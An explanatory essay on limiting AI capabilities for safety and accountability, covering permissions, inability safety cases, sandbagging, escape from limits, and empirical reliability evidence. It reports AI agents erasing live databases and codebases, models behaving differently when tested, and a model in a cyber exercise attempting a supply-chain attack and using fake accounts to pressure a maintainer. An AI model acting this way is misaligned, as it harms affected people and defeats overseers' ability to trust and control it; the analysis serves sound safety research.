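# Limiting what AI models can do as a safety or accountability measure

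## What it means to limit what an AI model can do

A capability limit is any deliberate measure that leaves an artificial intelligence (AI) model less able than its developer could have made it. A general cap would restrict the overall capability of every developer's models. Other limits remove ability in one field, such as hacking or the biology of weapons, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Supporters mostly want limits for safety, because a model that lacks the ability to do some kind of damage will not do it by accident or on anyone's orders. Limits also come up as a way to hold AI companies accountable, a different aim that needs different evidence. The debate is mainly about frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, especially language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code and can operate other software.

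### Capability, propensity and permissions

A coding agent is a language model connected to computer systems so that it can write programs, run commands and repair faults with little human help. If a company uses one on its own systems, could the agent delete the customer database?

Saying that an AI model "could" delete a database can refer to its capability, its propensity or its permissions. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. Any competent coding model can write the short command that deletes a database. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has the choice; a well-trained agent might leave live data alone through thousands of tasks. *Permissions* are the tools, data and systems that people let the model use, so an agent without access to the database can't delete it, however capable it is.

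AI agents have already destroyed code and data. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. In April 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and erased it, and backups recovered only part of the data. Antipov (2026) took the headline of his Russian article on the case, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, from the model's own message: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The lesson he drew was about the consequences of unrestricted access rights.

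The Opus 5 case illustrates the difference between a model's capabilities, its tendencies and its permissions. Developers want a coding model to be able to erase test databases, because that is routine work. Nothing in the reported facts suggests that the model tended to destroy customers' data; it mistook the live database for a test one. The mistake caused a loss because the model had permission to erase the live database.

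Permissions are also the easiest to establish, since an engineer can list them. Capability and propensity require testing, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge has limits. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Methods for measuring propensities are immature, and some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

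### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build a modern model in stages, and a limit can apply at any of them. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers (called parameters or weights) to get better at predicting what comes next. This stage often uses the most data and computation, and according to Bengio and colleagues it is the key stage in which a model forms its core knowledge. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and rewards success, which makes whatever led to that success more likely next time.

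A developer who wants a less capable model can use less training compute, meaning fewer arithmetic operations. The developer can also leave texts on a dangerous subject out of pretraining, or withhold reinforcement-learning tasks in that subject. Once the model is trained, the developer can try to make it forget the subject through further training, which researchers call unlearning. Finally, whoever deploys the model, often a customer rather than the developer, sets its permissions.

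Limits are harder to maintain on open-weight models because anyone can download the parameters, so the developer loses control of the model once it is released. Users can retrain it as they like and give it any access they have themselves.

### Kinds of limit

The forum post *Cap Model Size for AI Safety* proposes a simple form of the general cap, a ban on models above a couple of hundred billion parameters that would be built into the software packages developers use. Commenters objected that nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become, and that early models are unlikely to come within a factor of ten of the most efficient design possible. A determined user could also evade the ban by running an oversized model a few layers at a time, keeping each part under the limit. Commenters also questioned the premise that extra capability soon stops mattering. If a better model would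 raise accuracy from 99% to 99.9% in medicine or on the roads, opponents could plausibly blame the cap for deaths.

Most of these replies criticize the use of parameter count as the measure. Parameter count is a poor proxy for capability, but a regulator could try to cap something else. The objection about lost benefits is harder to avoid because it applies to any general cap that works.

Removing a skill sacrifices less of a model's usefulness. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens can still do accounting. But people with good uses for the missing skill, such as vaccine researchers, lose its help, and the developer has to find a method that removes the skill rather than hiding it.

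Bengio and colleagues distinguish three properties that make a system harder to control: *autonomy* (independence of action), *generality* (breadth of scope) and *intelligence* (competence at a task). AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. They think even a self-driving car that outdrove every human would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could do nothing except drive. The hardest systems to control combine all three properties, so a developer can make a system safer by limiting any one of them.

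The proposed remedy for autonomy is sandboxing, which means confining an agent so that it can affect the outside world only in restricted ways. For generality, it is unlearning in high-risk fields. For intelligence, it is matching the system to the difficulty and danger of the job, on the grounds that people often make simple requests, such as for a summary or a fact, that don't need the best model available. This is much milder than a general cap, because the stronger model still exists and someone has only chosen not to use it for that job.

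Sandboxing restricts a model's permissions but leaves its capabilities unchanged, so it fits a little awkwardly among methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities. If the sandbox fails, the model can use its full capabilities immediately, whereas a model that never had a hazardous skill would still have to acquire it.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, still argues that permissions should come first. He expresses an agent's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is the usable knowledge it can reach, and C is control, roughly what this section calls permissions. The three terms correspond to working out something new and acting on it, following a known method, and using power that someone has given the agent. Because C appears in every term, an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent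 it is. Lowering intelligence reduces only the first term and leaves the other two routes to harm open.

The formula is schematic, not a measured law, but Luuk also ran simulations. His agents search for useful discoveries in a pool of hypotheses, a share *r* of which is productive. With probability β (the measure of intelligence) an agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of a productive pick is β + (1 − β)*r*. One agent can therefore be faster than another by at most the ratio of their βs, so an agent with β = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. It was 8.6 times as fast in a digital setting with quick tests, but only 2.8 times as fast once Luuk added mandatory authorisation delays before ten of the hundred possible steps.

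Luuk offers the simulations as an illustration, not as a model of deployed systems. The ceiling also follows from his definition of intelligence as choosing better from a list of options that both agents share. This definition leaves out an agent that thinks of an option the other would never have listed. He grants that lowering β delayed progress in every scenario he ran. He also accepts that restricting control is futile if every complex system has a flaw that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually find. He doubts that premise, because finding a flaw, getting the access to exploit it and acting before anyone responds are separate hurdles. A reader who finds the premise more plausible than he does has a reason to want limits on capability as well.

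### How limits differ from safeguards and pauses

A safeguard blocks a use of a model without removing the underlying capability. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, or a filter blocks its answer, the model may still be able to give the explanation. Safeguards are easy to adjust and restrict legitimate users less than removing the capability would, but people can get round them. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use, although they add that developers have made attacks take much more work. Safeguards on open-weight models are easier to get round, because users can switch off any external filter.

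In a pause, developers temporarily stop training new frontier models, while models already in use keep all their abilities. Pacing is less strict and lets frontier models keep improving at a controlled rate. Both are closely related to the general cap, since a pause keeps the limit the same for a fixed period and pacing raises it on a schedule.

### Where the idea comes from

The standard starting point is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could keep control of a machine that far exceeded them in nearly every field. He divided the answers into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reproduces his table of capability-control methods. Boxing confines the system to approved channels. Incentive methods place it in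 an environment where it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are tests that shut it down if they detect signs of danger. Stunting, an early form of capability limit in the strict sense, constrains the system's cognitive abilities or its influence over key internal processes. Bostrom's "capability control" therefore includes restrictions on what a system is permitted to do, and older writing often uses the phrase in that broad sense.

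Bostrom was not enthusiastic about stunting. In a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples, and explains that a system stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little overcomes the handicap. Even if developers gave a system only facts about peptide chemistry, a sufficiently sharp mind might still infer a good deal about the world from them. Luuk reports that Bostrom also observed that a radically stunted system leaves it to some other system to set off explosive growth in machine intelligence. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, says that stunting delays the problem without solving it, but allows that a restrained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people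 reach a safer position.

A later objection is that limiting an AI may wrong the AI itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company that rolls back the abilities of an AI called Emma whenever they grow too fast. Doing this to a human would be wrong, so the company owes a justification for doing it to Emma. The objection has force only if it is possible to wrong an AI.

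In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed specific limits for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person across most mental work. They called an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. The idea came partly from video games, whose designers make computer-controlled enemies miss the first shot so that the player has a chance. For a safe AGI, they recommended a tiny working memory, built-in delays and no more than 10 gigabytes of storage, since a larger memory could hold something like the whole text of English Wikipedia. They also suggested copying human biases such as the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, which might spoil a machine's plans for a takeover.

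They acknowledged that the scheme assumed developers would reach AGI by imitating the brain, that it might be impossible to fit general intelligence inside such tight constraints, and that nobody could extend the design to a safe superintelligence. Their numbers are also outdated. At one byte per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, twenty times their ceiling. *Cap Model Size for AI Safety* would have set its limit at roughly that size.

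The idea reached the general public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. This was in effect a temporary general cap. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and that laboratories should use the time to develop joint safety rules and make existing systems safer and more accurate. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and the signatories said that point had come. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus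 that it can be safe, and strong public support. By 2026 leading developers were themselves calling for limits.

### What accountability requires

The 2023 signatories also asked for liability for harm that AI causes. They were right to list it separately from the pause, because limiting a machine does not provide everything accountability requires.

The most useful definition of accountability here comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, damages, a ruined reputation or a veto of its decisions by the forum. Bovens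 argues that consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. For the same reason, he does not consider transparency enough, so a company that only publishes a safety report for the general public is not yet accountable by his definition.

He also describes accountability as retrospective by nature, because the actor accounts for its conduct after the fact. It can still prevent harm, since people who expect to explain themselves tend to take more care.

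By this standard, the contrite messages that Cursor and Claude Opus 5 produced after wiping databases were not accountability. A model can output an explanation, but it has no money or contract to lose. Someone else has to be the actor, perhaps the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent around it, or the customer who gave it access to live data. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a client. The actor would have to justify its own conduct, such as the tests it ran, the warnings it gave or the access it granted.

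Whether a proposed limit reduces harm is therefore a separate question from whether it makes anyone answer for harm. If the developer had left the agent unable to delete data, the database would have survived and nobody would have had anything to explain. A court could also order full compensation without limiting what any model can do. A limit bears on accountability as well as harm when it becomes part of the relationship Bovens describes, either because a forum imposes it on a developer as a consequence or because a developer has accepted it as a duty and must explain any breach.

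## Why a limit could prevent harm whatever its cause

The main argument for capability limits is that a model that cannot do something will not do it by mistake, at a criminal's request, or in pursuit of its own goals. Most other safety measures address only one of these causes. Developers use alignment training to give a model the goals they intend, but a model with those goals can still mistake a live database for a test copy. Identity checks may keep criminals away from a model, but they do nothing about misalignment. A limit removes the ability to do the damage, which every cause depends on, so the developer doesn't have to predict the cause.

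### Adding up the harm

Expected harm is the average loss over a large number of tasks. It can be written as a sum over causes:

*H*(*c*) = Σ *fᵢ*(*c*) × *pᵢ*(*c*) × *sᵢ*

Here *c* is the model's capability, and *i* stands for error, misuse or misalignment. For each cause, *f* is how often it arises, *p* is the chance that it leads to harm at that level of capability, and *s* is the size of the harm.

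A capability limit mainly lowers *p* for misuse and misalignment. Criminals still try and the model still misbehaves as often as before, but fewer of these attempts cause harm. The limit may also raise *f* for errors, if a weaker model makes more mistakes at the same work. Alignment training lowers *f* for misalignment but not *p*, so a capable model that does misbehave is as dangerous as before. Training a model to refuse criminal requests lowers *p* for misuse until someone bypasses the refusals. Tighter permissions can lower *p* for every cause, which is why Luuk would put them first. A limit matters most where permissions fail or the job requires broad ones.

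This invented example illustrates how the terms interact. Suppose that in every million tasks a strong model makes 1,000 errors, receives 50 requests from people who want to misuse it, and commits one misaligned act. Suppose also that a limited model makes twice as many errors, but that misuse and misalignment are much less likely to cause harm.

| Cause (all figures invented) | Strong model | Limited model |
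|---|---|---|
| Error | 1,000 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $0.2 million | 2,000 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $0.4 million |
| Misuse | 50 × 0.2 × $1 million = $10 million | 50 × 0.02 × $1 million = $1 million |
| Misalignment | 1 × 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million | 1 × 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million |
| Total | $60.2 million | $2.4 million |

The limited model does about one twenty-fifth as much harm as the strong model. But its errors do twice as much harm, $0.4 million compared with $0.2 million, so someone who counted only errors would wrongly conclude that the limit made things worse. That mistake would be easy to make from a log of incidents, because errors cause about two thirds of the strong model's harmful incidents (20 out of 30.5 on average) but only a third of one percent of its total harm.

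The limited model would still cause slightly less harm overall if misuse and misalignment did 200 times less harm than the table assumes. But the limit only helps if those two causes pose some risk. They may pose none for a model that sorts a company's holiday requests, and then the limit would just produce more errors.

Perfect alignment training would remove the strong model's $50 million misalignment term and leave $10.2 million, still over four times the limited model's total. Combining perfect alignment with the limit would leave $1.4 million. The two measures affect different factors that are multiplied together, so a developer who can afford both doesn't have to choose between them.

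Most of the strong model's harm comes from something that happens once in a million tasks. A tester who watched the model do 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. This is a practical reason to prefer evidence about capability. A tester can ask a model to attempt something dangerous a hundred times instead of waiting for it to do so unprompted.

People disagree about how much of the risk comes from such rare events. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90% confident that current systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. Even if that stayed true of every system people ever built, RohanS believed, misalignment would pose a greater than 10% existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems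 that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. If RohanS is right, alignment training could succeed on almost all inputs and still leave substantial risk for a limit to reduce.

### What you don't have can't leak

Chemical engineers call a similar idea inherently safer design. According to AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, inspired Trevor Kletz's 1978 lecture "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". Kletz defined the approach as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment", according to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Added-on equipment, such as an alarm or a relief valve, can break, or someone can switch it off. As Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* points out, a plant that holds 100 litres of a toxic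 liquid cannot spill 1,000, and this is true no matter who opens the valve or why.

The standard example is Bhopal, in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant made the chemical only to turn it into pesticide. Storing it was convenient but unnecessary, according to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*. If the operators had used it as they made it, a broken pipe could have released only a few kilograms, compared with about a hundred tons from the storage tank. Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, blamed sabotage, while its critics blamed poor maintenance. The dispute mattered for liability, but a smaller stock would have meant a smaller leak whoever was right.

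In AI, filters and refusals resemble the added-on equipment, and leaving dangerous material out of a model's training resembles keeping a smaller stock. The parallel is weaker in some respects. Engineers can measure a stock in litres, but nobody has a comparable unit for a model's ability to hack. Smaller stocks also need smaller equipment, so the safer plant was often cheaper to build, whereas an AI developer who limits a model usually gives up something customers would pay for. Chemical engineers face trade-offs too. They may have to raise the temperature or pressure to work with less material, which introduces a new hazard, much as a limited model may make more errors.

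It also matters whether a product needs the hazard to do its job. Gasoline has to be flammable, although AIChE notes that a refinery can keep less of it on site and use safer equipment. A customer-service model can do its job without information on culturing pathogens, just as the Bhopal plant could have made its product without the hazard. A model for testing a bank's defences is more like the refinery, because its job is to find ways of breaking in.

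### Inability arguments

Developers can use the same reasoning to persuade a regulator or outside reviewer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. One kind for AI, the inability argument, is based on the claim that a model cannot do some specified harmful thing.

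To make this argument about hacking, a developer might start with a particular harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and work out what an attacker would need from the model. Testers then give the model tasks that use the same skills but are easier than the real attack. If the model fails these tasks even when experts try hard to get it to succeed, the developer infers that it would also fail at the attack. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals or its users' motives.

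The argument is weakest where it infers that a model can't do something because it failed a test. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that new prompts or further training can change its behaviour. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers haven't found the right way to prompt it.

Anthropic has relied on arguments of this kind. In 2025 it claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. These claims are about inability. A third claim, that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, is about propensity. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, agreed with reservations in its *Review of the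 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It said someone willing to pay for elaborate supporting software, such as a system that ran the model 1,000 times and took a vote, might have made the model reliable at hour-long programming tasks. METR thought even that would leave the model far short of what serious sabotage required.

A year later the models were much stronger. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in the argument for that estimate is again about ability: Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

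In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

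In terms of the formula, the reviewers were not confident that *f* was small for misalignment, so they relied on *p*. This is good support for the logic of limits, though it is a judgement, not a measurement. The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions.

The judgement will also go out of date, because METR was describing models as of July 2026 and developers keep making them more capable. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The evidence for inability is also getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software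 tasks, which were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR still believed, partly because of information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

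A developer may soon be unable to argue that its model is safe because it can't cause serious harm. It can try to replace that argument with strong evidence about the model's goals and the company's safeguards, which METR did not find in the August report. Alternatively, it can deliberately limit the model's capabilities so that the original argument still holds.

### The cost in usefulness

A limit low enough to make a model safe might make it too weak to be worth using. In the invented example, the limit prevents $57.8 million of harm per million tasks, or $57.80 per task. If the strong model's extra ability is worth more than that to the people it serves, the limit costs more than it saves. (This ignores the fact that customers get most of the benefit, while the victims of misuse are often strangers.)

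*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the objection further. It discusses a suggestion from senior people in the field that a powerful AI could be limited to talking, which sounds harmless, and could persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. To persuade people who have every reason to be suspicious, the AI would need a detailed understanding of how they think and react. An ability that general would be useful for many other things, just as a model trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

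The supplement is just as sceptical of an AI that only produces mathematical proofs for other software to check. Such a system might well be safe, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop the next developer from building something dangerous. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, did not transform the economy, and people began to expect a transformation only with ChatGPT, which was far more general.

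This objection is strong against plans that need a limited AI to protect the world from unlimited ones. It is weaker against limits in general, because most customers want AI for more modest tasks. Anthropic was already selling access to highly capable models in July 2026, when METR judged that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were too limited for the risk of catastrophe to be high. So for at least one period, models were both very useful and, on METR's best guess, too weak to cause that kind of disaster. There may never have been such a period for smaller harms, such as deleting a database, because the job itself requires the dangerous ability.

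### Systems with a reason to escape

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability. A system with aims of its own would therefore have a reason to get round its limit, whether by learning the missing skill, getting another model to supply it or arranging to be retrained. This would make it risky for a developer to rely on the limit alone.

Acquiring a missing skill, unlike escaping from a sandbox, might involve a model obtaining data and computing power without anyone noticing. A general cap on abilities could keep models too weak to do that. Removing one skill, such as the biology of weapons, would leave a model with the abilities it needs to escape.

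A limit can be worth having even if the model sometimes escapes it. Suppose the limited model in the example has a 10% chance of escaping its limit each time it commits a misaligned act, and is as dangerous as the strong model when it does. The chance of harm from such an act rises from 0.01 to 0.059 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5), and total harm rises from $2.4 million to $7.3 million, which is still about an eighth of the strong model's total. The calculation assumes that nobody has dropped other precautions because the limit made them feel safe.

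A harder problem is that a model might only appear to be limited because it deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 Anthropic argued that hiding general abilities would serve few strategic purposes, because a model that seems unreliable gets less use and less access. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model could benefit from misleading researchers about how fast abilities were growing while it waited for a better opportunity. If METR is right, an inability argument based only on tests makes an unstated assumption about propensity, namely that the model was trying.

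A developer that deliberately withheld certain texts, training tasks or computing power knows what it withheld, which gives it evidence of what the model can't do without relying on the model's cooperation. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a capable model may work out things that nobody taught it, but it would be hard for a model to fake.

### When delay makes failure worse

The formula covers a fixed period with models of fixed capability. A measure could reduce harm this year and still increase it over several decades. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that many safety measures do this.

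They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and help her climb higher without preventing the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
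2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't obviously become more dangerous over time.

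A permanent general cap is more like a short rope that keeps the climber near the ground than like the chalk, so the third premise is false of it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some kinds of AI research as possible consequences of their argument.

Removing particular skills carries a greater risk of speeding up AI development overall. A developer who has removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons may feel free to make it stronger in every other way. There would be fewer alarming incidents along the way, and AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so advance faster. A temporary cap raises a similar worry, because developers could advance quickly once it ended, using hardware and methods accumulated in the meantime.

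Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. And even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the later that happened, the worse the results would be.

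They have more trouble with a case of their own. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. If a catastrophe from AI will happen anyway, preventing the smaller disasters before it seems right for the same reason. They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that an early one might prompt people to take precautions.

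But if the later disasters are not certain, the first premise is in doubt too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that a limit reduces this to 0.2%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure falls from about 64% to about 10%. A failure under the limit would have to be nearly seven times as bad, on average, to cancel the benefit. If the yearly chance stayed constant forever, failure would eventually be certain, as Cappelen and colleagues assume. Their argument against a leaky or temporary limit is therefore strongest if the danger never ends and people never get better at handling it, and much weaker if people use the delay to learn how to build more capable systems safely.

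## Whether less capable models do less harm

People who argue for capability limits assume that more capable models do more harm. This is more plausible for misaligned acts and misuse than for errors, since less capable workers usually make more errors. But developers who make a model more capable almost always change its training in other ways too, so it is hard to tell which change caused any difference in harm.

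### Errors

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes. The larger models even got some easy questions wrong. Those models are long out of date, but a milder version of the pattern appeared in 2026.

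Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must either answer from memory or decline. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. Both could rise because Opus 5 declined fewer questions. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.49. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the model answered 93% of the questions, which implies that it got about 71% of them all right and 22% wrong.

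Whether this makes Opus 5 more harmful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Anthropic's figures are percentage points, Opus 5 gives 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Someone writing a pub quiz would accept that trade, but a nurse checking a dose should not if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

A developer could train Opus 5 to decline to answer more often without removing any of its knowledge. Removing knowledge while leaving the model just as willing to answer would produce more falsehoods. The problem is the model's propensity to answer, which a capability limit would not fix.

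Hesitation can also make a weaker model look safer than it is. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model investigates a failing job on a group of computers, and the evidence seems to support taking a healthy machine out of service. The older Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, a much stronger model, because it was more reluctant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly. The test contains only problems where the right choice is to do nothing, so a model that never did anything would get full marks. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time and got a perfect score, but it still erased a live database in the month of its release.

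Agents take many steps and can change things along the way, so we learn little about them from tests of single answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve things like browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time. Over that period the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks.

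One part of reliability is consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This doesn't show that limiting a model's capability makes it fail less, though predictable failures are easier to plan around.

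Another of their measures is closer to harm. They had a language model read through the customer-service runs and look for broken rules, such as making unauthorised changes to a booking, charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Their safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

which has much the same structure as the harm formula. The most capable models from each company broke the rules least often, and recent models did so much less than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. This is a small set of tasks, and the language model doing the judging makes mistakes of its own. Still, it is evidence that a weaker agent doing the same job would do more harm by accident.

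A separate worry is that stronger models fail in stranger ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias and variance. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. They defined

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

and usually collected at least 30 responses to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose,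 although that trend was noisy.

Higher incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, does not show that larger models are more dangerous. In an invented example, a small model has an error of 0.50 on hard questions, of which 0.20 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.12 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, yet the large model has less bias and less variance.

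The result does affect the type of failure to expect. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. A developer can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. When the researchers averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*. Averaging works for an exam question but not for an action that an agent can't undo, such as deleting a database. The researchers also warn that bias could dominate if developers train models on badly specified goals, which they believe was not a problem in their tasks.

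All these comparisons test weak and strong models on the same work. In practice, people give stronger models bigger jobs and check them less. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 10% of tasks and a supervisor catches nine out of ten, one task in a hundred ends badly. If its successor makes a serious mistake on only 3% of tasks and the company stops checking, three in a hundred end badly. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone. The best argument that a limit could reduce harm from errors is therefore that people would give a weaker model smaller jobs and check it more. A company could get the same benefit by continuing to check the better model.

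### Misaligned acts

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic ran an automated audit of its behaviour, with about 3,200 investigations for each model compared. The measures included how often a model acted without required human approval and how often it probed the limits of its sandbox without a task-related reason. Opus 5 did as well as or better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on all such measures. Opus 5 is substantially more capable than Opus 4.8, so it should have done worse if misbehaviour simply rose with capability.

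Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these conditions as deliberately permissive, meant to reveal what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This behaviour was coherent, since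 fake accounts are a sensible way to get malicious code past a maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

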